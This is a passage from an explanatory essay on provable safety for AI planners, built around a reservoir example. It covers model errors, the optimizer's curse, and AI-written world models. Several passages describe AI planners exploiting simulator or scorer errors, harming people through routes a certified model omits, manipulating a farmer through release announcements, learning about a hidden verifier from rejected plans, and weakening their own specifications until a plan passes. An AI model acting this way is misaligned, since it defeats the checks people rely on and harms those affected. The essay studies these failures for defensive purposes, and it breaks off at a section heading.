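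Risk calculations can go wrong in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if each of two redundant components fails with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n², as long as the failures are independent. Suppose the reservoir has two valves, either of which can prevent an overflow, and each jams one time in a thousand. If the jams were independent, both valves would jam one time in a million. But if 5 percent of each valve's jams come from a power cut that stops both, they jam together about one time in 20,000, which is about fifty times as often.

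### People who respond to the system

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on June 10, 2000, and closed two days later because it swayed sideways by as much as 7 centimetres under the crowd. Its designers had allowed for pedestrians' weight and footfall. Walkers also push slightly from side to side, but engineers generally expected these pushes to be out of step and mostly cancel out.

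When the ground moves sideways, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, and on average this adds to the movement. Engineers at Arup, the firm that had engineered the bridge, found in tests that each walker pushed with a force roughly proportional to the bridge's sideways speed. If that force is kv per walker and the bridge's own resistance to swaying is cv, then N walkers leave a net resistance of

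(c − Nk)v.

Any sway dies out while N is below c/k, but above c/k the net resistance is negative and the sway grows. In a controlled test on the northern span, the sway stayed small until about 160 people were walking, then built up quickly. Engineers still argue about the details. In the first explanations, walkers fell into step with the bridge, but Igor Belykh and colleagues argued in 2021 that walkers' efforts to keep their balance can start the sway without synchrony.

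Yozo Fujino and colleagues had described the effect on a crowded Japanese footbridge in 1993, but the loads that designers normally used did not include it. Experts trained on the same design codes might well have approved the Millennium Bridge's model in an audit.

To cover the walkers without anyone understanding their behavior, a cautious model would have had to allow for any sideways push a person can give, in any rhythm. A bridge with very little damping can swing fifty times as far under a rhythmic push as under a steady one, so a model in which the whole crowd may push in rhythm would rule out most long footbridges. Engineers needed to know how people react to design a bridge that was both safe and affordable.

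Economists know the general problem as the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that governments could not rely on statistical models fitted to past behaviour when choosing a new policy, because people change their behaviour in response to the policy. Suppose that unemployment, in percent, really follows

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

and that people have long expected inflation of 2 percent. An economist who leaves out expectations will fit the past perfectly with "6 − 0.5 × inflation", and will predict that holding inflation at 6 percent brings unemployment down to 3 percent. Once people come to expect 6 percent, unemployment goes back to 5.

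How much a change in policy shifts the relationships in a fitted model is an empirical question. Glenn Rudebusch found in 2005 that changes in American monetary policy up to then had probably been too small to shift them much. A powerful AI system that runs a grid or a supply chain may be a larger change than a new central bank chair. Dalrymple and colleagues give the modest example that human drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them, in which case a safety record from the early years no longer applies. They advise developers to assume that powerful AI will create situations unlike those in the data.

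The critique has less force against physical limits such as the capacity of the farmer's pump, at least until the farmer buys another one.

### Attackers

An attacker can deliberately cause events that would otherwise be rare. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware, and cite research on RowHammer, a weakness in which repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in the rows next to it. Proofs about software normally assume that memory keeps whatever the program wrote there. Ordinary programs almost never read memory this way, so years of normal operation would not reveal the danger, but an attacker can do it at will.

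Verdi's server used line breaks and spaces to separate commands but did not check for them in what users typed, so a user could hide a second command inside the first.

Security proofs usually include an attacker with a stated list of abilities. In lecture slides about the Wi-Fi work, Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2005 proof, says that a proof in the model rules out attacks that use only these abilities. Some verified software has held up well against skilled attackers, so the list can be good enough. But nobody can estimate the chance of an attack outside the list from how often such attacks have happened. A planner that searches hard for profitable plans may also find the same openings without hostile intent.

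### Small errors of form

An omission can also be tiny. In 2014 the philosopher Roman Frigg and three co-authors described a pond in which the fish population, x, as a share of its maximum, changes each period according to

next x = 4x(1 − x) × [0.98 + 0.08x(1 − x)].

The modeler leaves out the part in square brackets and uses 4x(1 − x). This is never wrong by more than 0.005 in one step. But the model roughly doubles small differences at each step, on average, so the error grows quickly. Starting from 0.3, the model gives 0.04 after ten steps, while the true equation gives 0.35.

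Forecasters handle unpredictable systems by running a model from many nearby starting points and reporting probabilities. Frigg and his co-authors did the same with the pond and found that the model's probabilities were badly misleading within eight steps. Someone who used them to set betting odds could expect to go bankrupt. Replacing exact forecasts with probabilities, the usual remedy for chaos, therefore fails if the equation is slightly wrong. Frigg's group named this the hawkmoth effect and argued that it undermines detailed local climate projections.

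William Goodwin and Eric Winsberg replied in 2016 that the pond is a poor guide to climate science, because the damage a small error does depends on what people use the model for. Winsberg and two other co-authors added in 2019 that no mathematical result shows that such behaviour is typical of nonlinear models. Frigg and Leonard Smith answered in 2022 that the criticisms missed their claim, which concerned models with a particular kind of instability.

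The critics have the stronger argument about how general the effect is. But anyone offering a safety guarantee must show that their own model is free of it, and can't rely on what is typical. Whether a guarantee survives an error in the model depends largely on the specification. A forecast of the fish population at step ten is worthless, but both equations keep x between 0 and 1 forever, so a proof of those bounds still holds. Guarantees for the reservoir are also less vulnerable when its gates respond to the level, because gaps then shrink from hour to hour.

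### Whether explicit assumptions help

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit, and this was true in some of the failures above. The proofs about Wi-Fi encryption stated that counter values must not repeat, and the algorithm behind Chapar explicitly assumed a reliable network. That made the faults easy to understand afterwards, but nobody had checked the assumptions in time.

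An explicit assumption is useful if somebody is responsible for checking it. Paulson says every such assumption "needs to be addressed somehow", though not always by a proof. He asked a colleague, Gerwin Klein, what was left to test in seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer) whose functions are fully verified. Klein's list included code assumed to be correct in the proof, the system's speed, and whether its interface does what its designers intended.

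Other omissions are not written down anywhere. Probably no one at Thule wrote down the assumption that the moon gives no radar echo. Everything left out of a model falls under a single blanket assumption that nothing outside the model matters, and auditors can't check that assumption item by item. Smith illustrates this with a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its contents between 3 and 6 degrees. The contract does not forbid a refrigerator that flings projectiles when opened, and it doesn't cover a customer who puts a running toaster inside. People fill such gaps with common sense, which a verifier lacks.

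Testing in the real world depends on a different assumption, that the test resembles later use. People in a crowd on a real bridge will adjust their steps to keep their balance whether or not any engineer has heard of the effect. A test can still miss the danger, since a hundred walkers on that northern span would have noticed nothing wrong. Software is worse, and Paulson compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Proofs are good at finding rare failures of this kind, while experience in the field is good at finding what a model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues' reply fairly defends using proofs but gives no reason to use them alone, and they themselves recommend a mixture of methods.

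They also argue that if no world model can be accurate enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, then presumably nothing can. That may be true if "ensure" means "prove", but most of the confidence people have in machines is weaker than that. As Smith observes, they usually accept a program because it has worked reliably in its intended setting for a long time.

### When an omission voids the guarantee

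A guarantee may still hold when the model leaves something out. Suppose the farmer's second pump lets the inflow fall to zero, so that the real range is 0 to 15 rather than the model's 5 to 15. Under the three-release plan, the level can fall by 10 units in an hour while it is between 40 and 60, but it stops falling once it is below 40 because the gates are shut. From a start of 50, it never falls below 30. With the jammed valve, however, the same plan leads to an overflow.

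An omitted factor voids a guarantee if, alone or together with other things, it could cause the specified harm while the system follows the plan, with a probability that is not small compared with the risk the guarantee claims. Let r be the risk the verifier has calculated, and let q be the chance that something outside the model causes the harm within the horizon. The real risk is then at most r + q.

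Suppose the valve jams on one day in 10,000 and a jam always leads to an overflow. If the verified risk was 1 percent a day, jams raise it to 1.01 percent, and the guarantee is still roughly right. If the verified risk was one in a million, the real risk may be about a hundred times higher, and the guarantee is void. If the plan is proved never to fail in the model, the verified risk is zero and the entire risk comes from jams.

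The value of q has to be estimated for the world with the plan in operation. Maintenance records may be good enough for a worn valve, but past records can be misleading when people adapt to the system, and q may be close to 1 when an attacker already knows the weak spot. When nobody can put a limit on q, the guarantee should include the condition it depends on, such as "safe as long as the valve works".

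This test only works for omissions somebody has thought of. For the others, the best available evidence is how often similar systems have failed for reasons their models left out. Suppose a hundred comparable dams had three such accidents over thirty years. That is one accident per thousand dam-years, and an engineer who quotes a much lower rate for a new dam needs to show how it differs from those hundred.

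## What a strong planner does with a model's errors

Records from a hundred dams are a fair guide to another dam only if it is operated in much the same way. A planner that searches thousands of plans for the one its model rates highest may operate the dam very differently. Any plan the model overrates moves up the ranking, so the top plan is more likely than most to be there because of an error. A model can therefore be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the one plan that is carried out.

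### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and its estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is too high by about 3.2 on average. The average overestimate is 0.85 for three plans, 1.54 for ten, and about 4.9 for a million. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse.

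*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, for any set of unbiased estimates, the option with the highest estimate is on average worth no more than its estimate. That option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so it is overrated by at least as much as the best option is. The best option's estimate is unbiased, so its average error is zero.

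The curse weakens when the options really differ, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. But it weakens more slowly than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in their simulation in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*. With three options one standard deviation apart, the winner is overrated by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper. Errors that all the plans share do less harm. If the modelers overestimate the reservoir's inflow, the forecast level is too high by the same amount for every fixed schedule of outflows, so ranking the schedules by level gives the same order.

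Risk estimates are just as vulnerable. Suppose each of 1,000 plans has a 1 percent risk of causing a flood, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of a factor of three. The plan that looks safest will typically seem to have a risk of about 0.03 percent.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the plans' true values vary around m with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the corrected estimate is

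m + (estimate − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

For 1,000 equally good plans, τ is zero, so every estimate becomes m. If the variances are right, the winning plan is no longer overrated on average. Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities are supposed to come from. This is hard to answer for a planner, because σ has to describe the model's errors about plans nobody has tried.

### Plans at the edge of the model

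A planner can also go wrong without any random noise. Suppose the reservoir feeds turbines that produce more power when the water is high, so the planner is rewarded for keeping the level high. In the exact-inflow model, the best plan is to fill the reservoir to 100 in five hours and hold it there. With an outflow of 10, an inflow of 11 causes a flood within the hour only if the reservoir is at 100, which is one of 101 whole-number levels, but the plan keeps it at that level for 19 hours of the day. An engineer who tested the model's predictions of whether a flood would occur within the hour at every level would find them right 99 percent of the time.

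A safety margin helps only if it is at least as large as the real error. If the engineers lower the limit in the model to 95, the planner will hold the level at 95.

### Agents that play the model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to play a version of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. The agent practised only inside a neural network that had learned to predict the game from 10,000 rounds of random play. A setting called temperature controlled how random the network's predictions were.

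| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the game, so the agents with nearly perfect scores in the model played the real game no better than chance. At the temperature in the top row, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The model had lost the main danger, so this is not quite a case of exploitation. Earlier runs are a better example, because the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed. More randomness made such tricks harder to find, and the agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the game than in the model.

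Robots can also learn to exploit a model's errors. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, a 2026 paper, describes a humanoid robot that had to pick up a box. In the learned model, the box would jump into the robot's grasp when the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose, and the robot learned to exploit this during training. The researchers had the real robot perform the same movement, recorded what happened and retrained the model on the recordings. This works well when the worst outcome is a failed grasp, but nobody can collect data on dam failures this way.

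If planners exploit errors, more search should make the results worse. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested this on simulated robot tasks, using a scorer trained on human preferences to rate outcomes. More search lowered the true return on every task except opening a window. With a perfect scorer, more search maintained or improved the return on every task but one, so the scorer's errors were the likely cause. A scorer trained on 300 human labels failed fastest.

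The same experiments separate the two mechanisms. On one task, the scorer's rating of what the robot did rose sharply while the true return fell, which suggests that the planner had found states the scorer overrates. On another, the rating fell too, which fits the optimizer's curse, since the plans looked good when the planner chose them and worse once it replanned.

More accurate predictions do not reliably solve the problem. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) made 18 copies of a published model of a four-legged robot and trained each further on new physics data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. Policies trained in the original could walk, but policies trained in 13 of the 18 copies failed. The study covers one robot on flat ground, tested in a physics simulation that Singh built.

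Where the errors occur may explain some of this. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) paired imagined and real play in 26 Atari games and swapped real frames into the imagined sequences to see which replacements changed the total score. The errors that affected the score were concentrated at moments when the player scored or the game ended. The equivalent moments for the reservoir would be the hours when it overflows or runs dry, which are rare in any ordinary record.

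### How general the problem is

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversed ranking. Let J be a plan's real value and Ĵ its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two plans, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

If the planner may use any plan, including those whose rules change over time, the model is exploitable unless all plans rank in exactly the same order in the model as in reality, or all plans score equally in one of the two.

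This is not always a serious problem, because the two plans may differ only slightly, or both may be safe. Also, if no plan's real risk is more than x above its calculated risk, the same is true of the chosen plan, however hard the planner searched. But engineers usually estimate x from plans they have already tried, and search leads away from those. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends checking whether an optimizer can exploit a learned simulator, as well as how realistic the simulator looks.

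Several recent experiments found little harm from exploitation of model errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that search in different ways. With plans ten steps long, predicted results exceeded actual results by about 2 points for every planner, and a planner that followed the model's gradients was no worse than one that sampled plans at random. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only a small gap between predicted and actual returns on one task, probably because its planner looked a short way ahead and replanned at every step. In *PlayWorld* (2026), some robot policies learned to exploit the model but often worked well on the real robot anyway, perhaps because the situations they exploited never arose there. On a real two-armed robot, *GroundedDream* (2026) found that correcting a model's physics raised the success rate by 12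 percentage points, but training in the uncorrected model had already raised it by 8.

These results are good news for robotics, but they concern average performance. A policy that works nine times in ten is a success by that standard, whereas a guarantee would also have to cover the tenth time.

### What happens to things the objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes. People want more of each, but a constraint limits how much of everything is possible. An AI system increases an objective that includes only some of the attributes. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted attribute further and use what this frees to increase an included one.

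Their example is a service that recommends content. It has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community), whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the others at 7, for a total of 16, and the objective counts only the first two. As the system shifts resources towards them, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14, when the first two are at 7.07 and the others at zero. Somebody who checked the results early on would have concluded that the objective was good.

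In this example the loss stops there because no attribute can go below zero. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. The loss occurs whichever attributes are mentioned, as long as some are missing.

The attributes also have to compete for a limited resource. Water held back for the turbines does not reach the irrigation canals, so a planner rewarded only for power will leave the canals short of water, but it gains nothing by damaging the paint on the gates. The theorem is about objectives, but it matters for world models too, because a specification can refer only to what the model contains.

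Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the system to hold constant every attribute that is missing from its objective. Any gain in a suitable objective is then a real gain, but the designers would have to protect things they never listed. The second is for people to keep updating the objective so that it always covers what they currently care about most. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

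### Pessimism, bounded goals and worst-case proofs

A pessimistic planner lowers the scores of plans that enter regions where the model is unreliable. *HaWMPO* (2026) does this by penalizing stretches of imagined video that it identifies as hallucinated. Another common method is to train several predictors and subtract their disagreement from the reward. Singh tested this measure on the legged robot's model, which has five predictors, and found that their disagreement ranked the errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 a hundred steps ahead. But only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation. If the errors followed a bell curve, a well-calibrated estimate would capture 68 percent, and the predicted spread would be about 17 times too small.

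Disagreement can therefore steer a planner away from the worst regions, but it can't support a numerical guarantee. The planner will favour plans whose penalty is too small, so the optimizer's curse applies to the penalty as well.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a different precaution, requiring specifications to be bounded so that a plan can satisfy them completely and "relieve optimisation pressure". For the reservoir, "keep the level between 35 and 65" is bounded, so the planner has nothing more to gain once a plan achieves it. If the instruction were to keep the level as high as possible, the planner would always have a reason to keep searching.

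The benefit disappears if the planner is maximizing something else. Suppose 500 plans have a real flood risk of 0.01 percent, another 500 have a risk of 1 percent, and the limit is 0.1 percent. If the model's errors are again a factor of three, about 491 of the safer plans and 9 of the dangerous ones pass. A planner that accepts any plan that passes has a 1.8 percent chance of picking a dangerous one. If the dangerous plans are also the most profitable, a planner that maximizes profit among the plans that pass will pick one. Customers will want profit as well as safety, so this case is likely to be common.

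Worst-case proofs are the strongest remedy. If the model allows everything the real system can do, then every plan that passes is safe, however the planner chose it. The guarantee has to cover all the plans at once. If each certificate separately has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, then about 10 of 1,000 certified plans are unsafe, and a planner may select one of them. If there is instead a 99 percent chance that the model is sound for every plan, the chance that the planner selects an unsafe certified plan is at most 1 percent.

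Selection cannot defeat a sound model, but it can make a nearly sound one much more dangerous. Suppose the model allows inflows from 5 to 15 and the planner again earns a reward for a high level. Its best plan is to release 85 units less than the present level, so that

next level = 85 + inflow.

The level then stays between 90 and 100 forever, and the proof is valid. But if the river ever delivers 16 units in an hour, the reservoir floods in that hour. The three-release plan is also provably safe in the same model, and under it the reservoir would flood in a single hour only if the inflow exceeded 50 units. The first plan is much more fragile only because of the planner's goal. Engineers who use a strong planner should therefore make the model wider than they would for a human operator, or require a margin that the planner cannot trade away.

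### A planner that knows more than the certified model

The gatekeeper's model has to be simple enough for people to audit, but the AI that proposes plans does not. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can reach a wide range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Its choice reveals which one it has the better chance of reaching, and enough such choices pin down the probabilities in its environment. If the agent can handle sequences of n subgoals, and its failure rate relative to the best possible agent is at most δ, then the error in a recovered probability P is at most

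√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When n is 1,000 and δ is 0.1, the error for a probability of one half is at most about 0.024. For a probability of 0.001, the error can reach 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a capable agent may still have learned nothing about rare events. The theorem assumes a fully observed environment with finitely many states and fixed rules.

Suppose an AI runs the dam for revenue and has learned that a power station downstream needs the river for cooling. The certified model contains only the reservoir. Starting at a level of 50, the AI shuts the gates for three hours. With inflow of at most 15 an hour, the level cannot pass 95, so the plan has a valid proof. The plan also forces the power station to shut down, which raises the price of the dam's electricity.

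A valid proof does not make the AI's choice among provable plans trustworthy. If one provable plan in a million does serious harm by a route the model omits, a planner unaware of the route will choose such a plan about once in a million choices, but a planner that knows about the route and benefits from it may do so every time. Accident records from other dams are therefore no basis for estimating the chance of harm from outside the model, unless similar planners ran those dams.

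Richens and colleagues propose extracting the agent's knowledge and using it to improve safety, and they note that the extracted model gets more accurate as the agent gets more capable. Such a model could help auditors find mistakes in the probabilities they already track. But auditors must write their questions in terms of known states of the environment, so they have to think of the power station before they can ask about it.

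The designers could also calculate the AI's reward entirely inside the certified model. The AI would then gain nothing from knowing about the power station, provided that training makes it pursue only this reward.

### Leaving people out on purpose

Some researchers would go further and use the planner's ignorance as a safety measure. If the planner's model has no variable for the operators' beliefs, the planner cannot search for plans that change them. If the model leaves out the AI itself, the planner cannot work out how to avoid being switched off. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for the AI that writes proofs. It would learn only mathematics and computer science, interact only with a theorem prover, and so have little knowledge it could use to seek power. They also mention specifications that give an AI no incentive to influence or learn about the outside world.

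For a theorem prover this seems sensible, because mathematics doesn't depend on the people around it. It is harder for an AI that manages anything people use. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that can reliably reach long-term goals in an environment has to learn how that environment works. They also prove that agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need no world model, but such agents can't plan. An AI that balances an electricity grid must predict demand, which depends on people's decisions.

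Effects that the model leaves out still occur. Leaving people out of the model removes one reason for the planner to harm them, but it also removes the information the planner needs to avoid harming them by accident. For example, a reservoir planner with no concept of people will never try to frighten anyone, but it may release a wave of water at the hour when children cross the river below the dam.

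Training can also bring people's behavior back into a model that has no variable for them. Suppose the dam announces its releases in advance, and the farmer upstream pumps more water whenever a large release is coming. A model trained on the records will predict that these announcements lower the inflow. The planner can then use announcements to control the river, in effect by manipulating the farmer.

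Leaving the AI itself out of the model can also cause failures. Suppose technicians will switch the controller off at noon for repairs, and the gates will stay wherever it last set them. A controller whose model does not include itself cannot prepare for the shutdown. If the gates happen to be shut at noon, the reservoir can overflow, as it did with the jammed valve.

One way to keep some of the benefit is to have the planner search in a narrow model without people and the verifier check each plan against a wider model that includes them. The verifier could then reject the wave of water without giving the planner a reason. But each rejection gives the planner information about the wider model, and a planner that may submit a million plans can learn a great deal about people from the verdicts.

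## World models written by AI and checked by people

A hydrologist can write the reservoir's equation in a minute, but a model of a national electricity grid, with its power stations, markets and weather, could take a team years. In the gatekeeper workflow, AI systems therefore do most of the writing and people do most of the reviewing. Language models already write good models of small, well-described systems, but the evidence that people can review these models is much weaker.

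### From a description to a program

The language model gets a description of the system, often with some records of its behaviour. It writes a program that takes the present state and an action and returns the next state. For the reservoir with exact inflow, two lines of Python are enough:

```
def step(level, outflow):
    return level + 10 - outflow
```

Other software runs the program on recorded cases and sends the mismatches back for repair. *Mind-Studio* (2026), a system for games with hidden information, returns up to 20 mismatches at a time, for at most three rounds. A conventional planner, such as the tree search used in chess programs, then tries out sequences of actions in the finished program.

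Researchers call these programs code world models. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) credits one early version to Dainese and colleagues, who in 2024 had a language model edit a program while a search procedure kept the versions that best fit the data. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes how Lehrach and colleagues turned written game rules into complete simulators in 2025.

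Writing a program has a big advantage over having the language model predict each step, because a correct program stays correct however long it runs. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* compares the two methods in three simple simulated worlds. The programs matched the true rules for 20 steps in all 24 trials, and the step-by-step predictions never did.

Progress on games has been fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In May, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) described an agent that wrote a Python model of each game, checked it against past observations and used it to plan. The agent solved 15 of the 25 public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that by July a simpler version with a newer language model completed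 every level of all 25, in fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline. The games were public before the newer language model came out, so results on unseen games may be worse.

An agent limited to keeping a written description of each game also completed every level when the language model ran at its highest effort setting. Capable AI systems may therefore not need to write a model that people can run and inspect, so anyone who wants to audit such a model will have to require one.

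Programs still go wrong when many rules interact. In *World-Time Compute*, a small language model with 7 billion parameters wrote perfect programs for worlds with four interacting rules, but its accuracy was 53 percent with eight rules and 15 percent with sixteen. Larger models will presumably cope with more rules. Physical contact is also hard to model. In *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), programs from only one of three language models passed all nine tests of contact physics. Programs from the other two passed at most three and eight tests, respectively, but still improved planning on a block-pushing task.

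### Planning languages

AI systems can also write models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which many existing planners can read. A PDDL domain lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. For example, opening a gate might require the gate to be closed and have power, with the effect that the gate is open. A separate problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal.

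An action in the model changes only the facts listed as its effects, so leaving out an effect can make the model false, not just incomplete. Suppose the model includes the fact that the footbridge is dry, and the author forgets that opening the gate floods it. The model then wrongly predicts that the footbridge will stay dry when the gate opens.

Automatic feedback rarely catches a danger missing from the model. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) gives the language model feedback on syntax errors, unsupported features and failures to find a plan. Leaving out a danger causes none of these, and it usually makes a plan easier to find. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) gives richer feedback, including known plans and landmarks (facts that every successful plan must make true at some point),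 but somebody has to supply them.

Language models also tend to answer when they should decline. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) found that language models wrote formal goals for requests that the domain could not express. If someone asked for a safe footbridge and the domain included only water levels, a language model might write "level below 100", which a planner would accept.

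Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested how reliable automatic acceptance is. Their system accepts a problem file if it parses, fits the domain, has a valid plan and passes review by a language model acting as critic. On problems with time or numbers, the system accepted 73 percent of the files when the language model writing them had an example to follow, but only 7 percent matched the reference version. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since a task can have several correct encodings, so Rosa and colleagues checked 24 outputs by hand. Three of the 12 that the critic had accepted misrepresented the task, and 8 of the 12 that it had rejected were faithful. Common faults included incomplete starting states and missing numerical values.

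*PDDLCoder* (2026) tests its generated files in 23 domains by carrying out the resulting plans, but does not claim that the files are equivalent to the originals. This is reasonable for finding a plan that works, but a safety proof also depends on how the file models every plan that fails.

### What "verified" covers

The system in *World-Time Compute* accepts a program if it has the right form and runs without breaking its declared invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as a level never being negative. A second language model may also criticize the program. These checks improved accuracy, but they accepted every program written by a language model with only 3 billion parameters, and none of those programs followed the rules in every case.

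"Verified" can therefore refer to several different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | How to check it | A reservoir error that can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program keeps its invariants in the cases tried | Run it | It adds evaporation instead of subtracting it |
| The program follows the written rules | Thorough tests, or a proof | The rules don't mention that valves can jam |
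| The plan is safe in the program | The verifier | The same |
| The rules describe the real reservoir | Measurements, and people who know the site | A danger that nobody measured or thought of |

For small systems, a computer can check whether the program follows the rules in every possible case. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) compared an AI-written model of tic-tac-toe with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no difference that could affect play.

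Larger systems need sampling, which can miss a rare rule. Aguilar Martín used a chess-like game on a small board and added a rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. The rule decides only 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. He gave a language model the rules without this one and tested its programs on about 40 random games. If a rule comes up in a fraction r of games, N independent games all miss it with probability

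(1 − r)^N,

which is 36 percent here. Nine of 20 programs passed with perfect accuracy, all of them in samples where the rule never came up. A planner using these programs then won only 34.5 percent of its games against an opponent that knew the true rules, compared with 49.9 percent for a planner that knew them too.

The same formula applies to rare failures in the reservoir. If a valve jams on one day in 10,000, there is a 69 percent chance that ten years of daily records will contain no jam.

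When the rule did appear in the sample, the test rejected every program that lacked it. But the language models couldn't work out the rule themselves. Even with 54 real examples of it, their programs stayed at about 96 percent accuracy. When Aguilar Martín put the rule in the description, the language model programmed it correctly on the first attempt. *World-Time Compute* reports a similar gap, with perfect accuracy from written rules and 43 percent from recorded behaviour alone. A language model four times as large did no better.

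The program therefore tends to omit whatever the description omits, and people's descriptions omit a lot. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) used example arrangements of objects that followed twelve rules. When participants wrote formal specifications, at least 80 percent included each of three rules, but no more than 20 percent included any one of the other nine. The rules appeared more often in arrangements that participants made themselves, so people may demonstrate requirements that they would not think to write down.

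AI could do better on a real reservoir than these experiments suggest. Aguilar Martín's game was deliberately unfamiliar to the language model, but a model trained on engineering textbooks can draw on information about real hazards, such as jammed valves. If prompted, it might add dangers that the hydrologist forgot.

### The simplest model that answers the question

The author of a model also has to decide what to leave out. *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI system build, for each question it faces, the simplest model that keeps every distinction the answer depends on.

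In symbols, let a(s) be the model's description of a real state s, and let Q(s, π) be the true answer to a question about plan π, such as whether the reservoir overflows. The description keeps enough detail if

a(s) = a(s′) implies Q(s, π) = Q(s′, π)

for every plan π under consideration. Two reservoirs at the same level but with water at different temperatures give the same answer, so the model can leave out temperature. If one has a working valve and the other's valve is stuck, the answers may differ, so the valve belongs in the model.

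Thorpe and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that has to pour half a glass of an unknown liquid. Honey flows more slowly than water, so the robot must tilt the glass for longer, and a picture may not reveal the viscosity. The robot first makes a fixed test pour. Software then simulates this pour with many possible viscosities, using a model that leaves out colour and lighting. It picks the viscosity whose simulated pour best matches how the receiving glass filled and how much liquid spilled or stayed behind. The planner uses that viscosity to choose the real pour.

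In another example, the question is whether a truck can cross a flooded road. Aerial images show the shape of the land but not the forces on a truck, so Thorpe and colleagues add a simulation of the water and treat the truck as a rigid body. In this model, the truck fails to cross. The images also don't show how firm the ground is or how fast the water flows, so the researchers want the answer to include the assumptions made about both or to give results for a range of values.

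They envisage an "orchestrator" that would start from a library of known models, pick the variables and equations automatically, and report when it has too little information. Nobody has built a general orchestrator, and they call building one the central open problem. The problem is partly circular, because deciding which details can change the answer requires some knowledge of a more detailed model.

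A gatekeeper makes the problem harder, because the experts approve the model before they see any plan. Suppose the valve is already set to release 10 units an hour. A plan that keeps the outflow at 10 works even if the valve is stuck, but the three-release plan needs the valve to move. The experts therefore need a model that keeps the distinctions relevant to every plan the AI might propose, and such a model may be far from simple. They could instead approve a small model along with a short list of permitted kinds of plan.

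### Agents that revise their own models

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes a research agenda in which agents write new models while they work. When an agent meets something unfamiliar, a language model proposes a specification and writes a small world model in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems. A verifier checks the world model against the specification and returns counterexamples, and the language model revises its work. The agent then acts, collects new observations and repeats the process.

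This would update models much faster than human experts could. But the language model may also revise the specification, as it does in the agenda's example of a delivery robot that finds a corridor blocked. When a proof fails, the agent can find a better plan, correct the model, or weaken the specification until the old plan passes. The agenda also suggests rewarding the language model for programs that pass verification, which could favour weaker specifications. One safeguard is to lock the specification once people have approved it. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that writes specifications for computer programs, freezing each part after acceptance so that later repairs can't weaken it.

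### What reviewers notice

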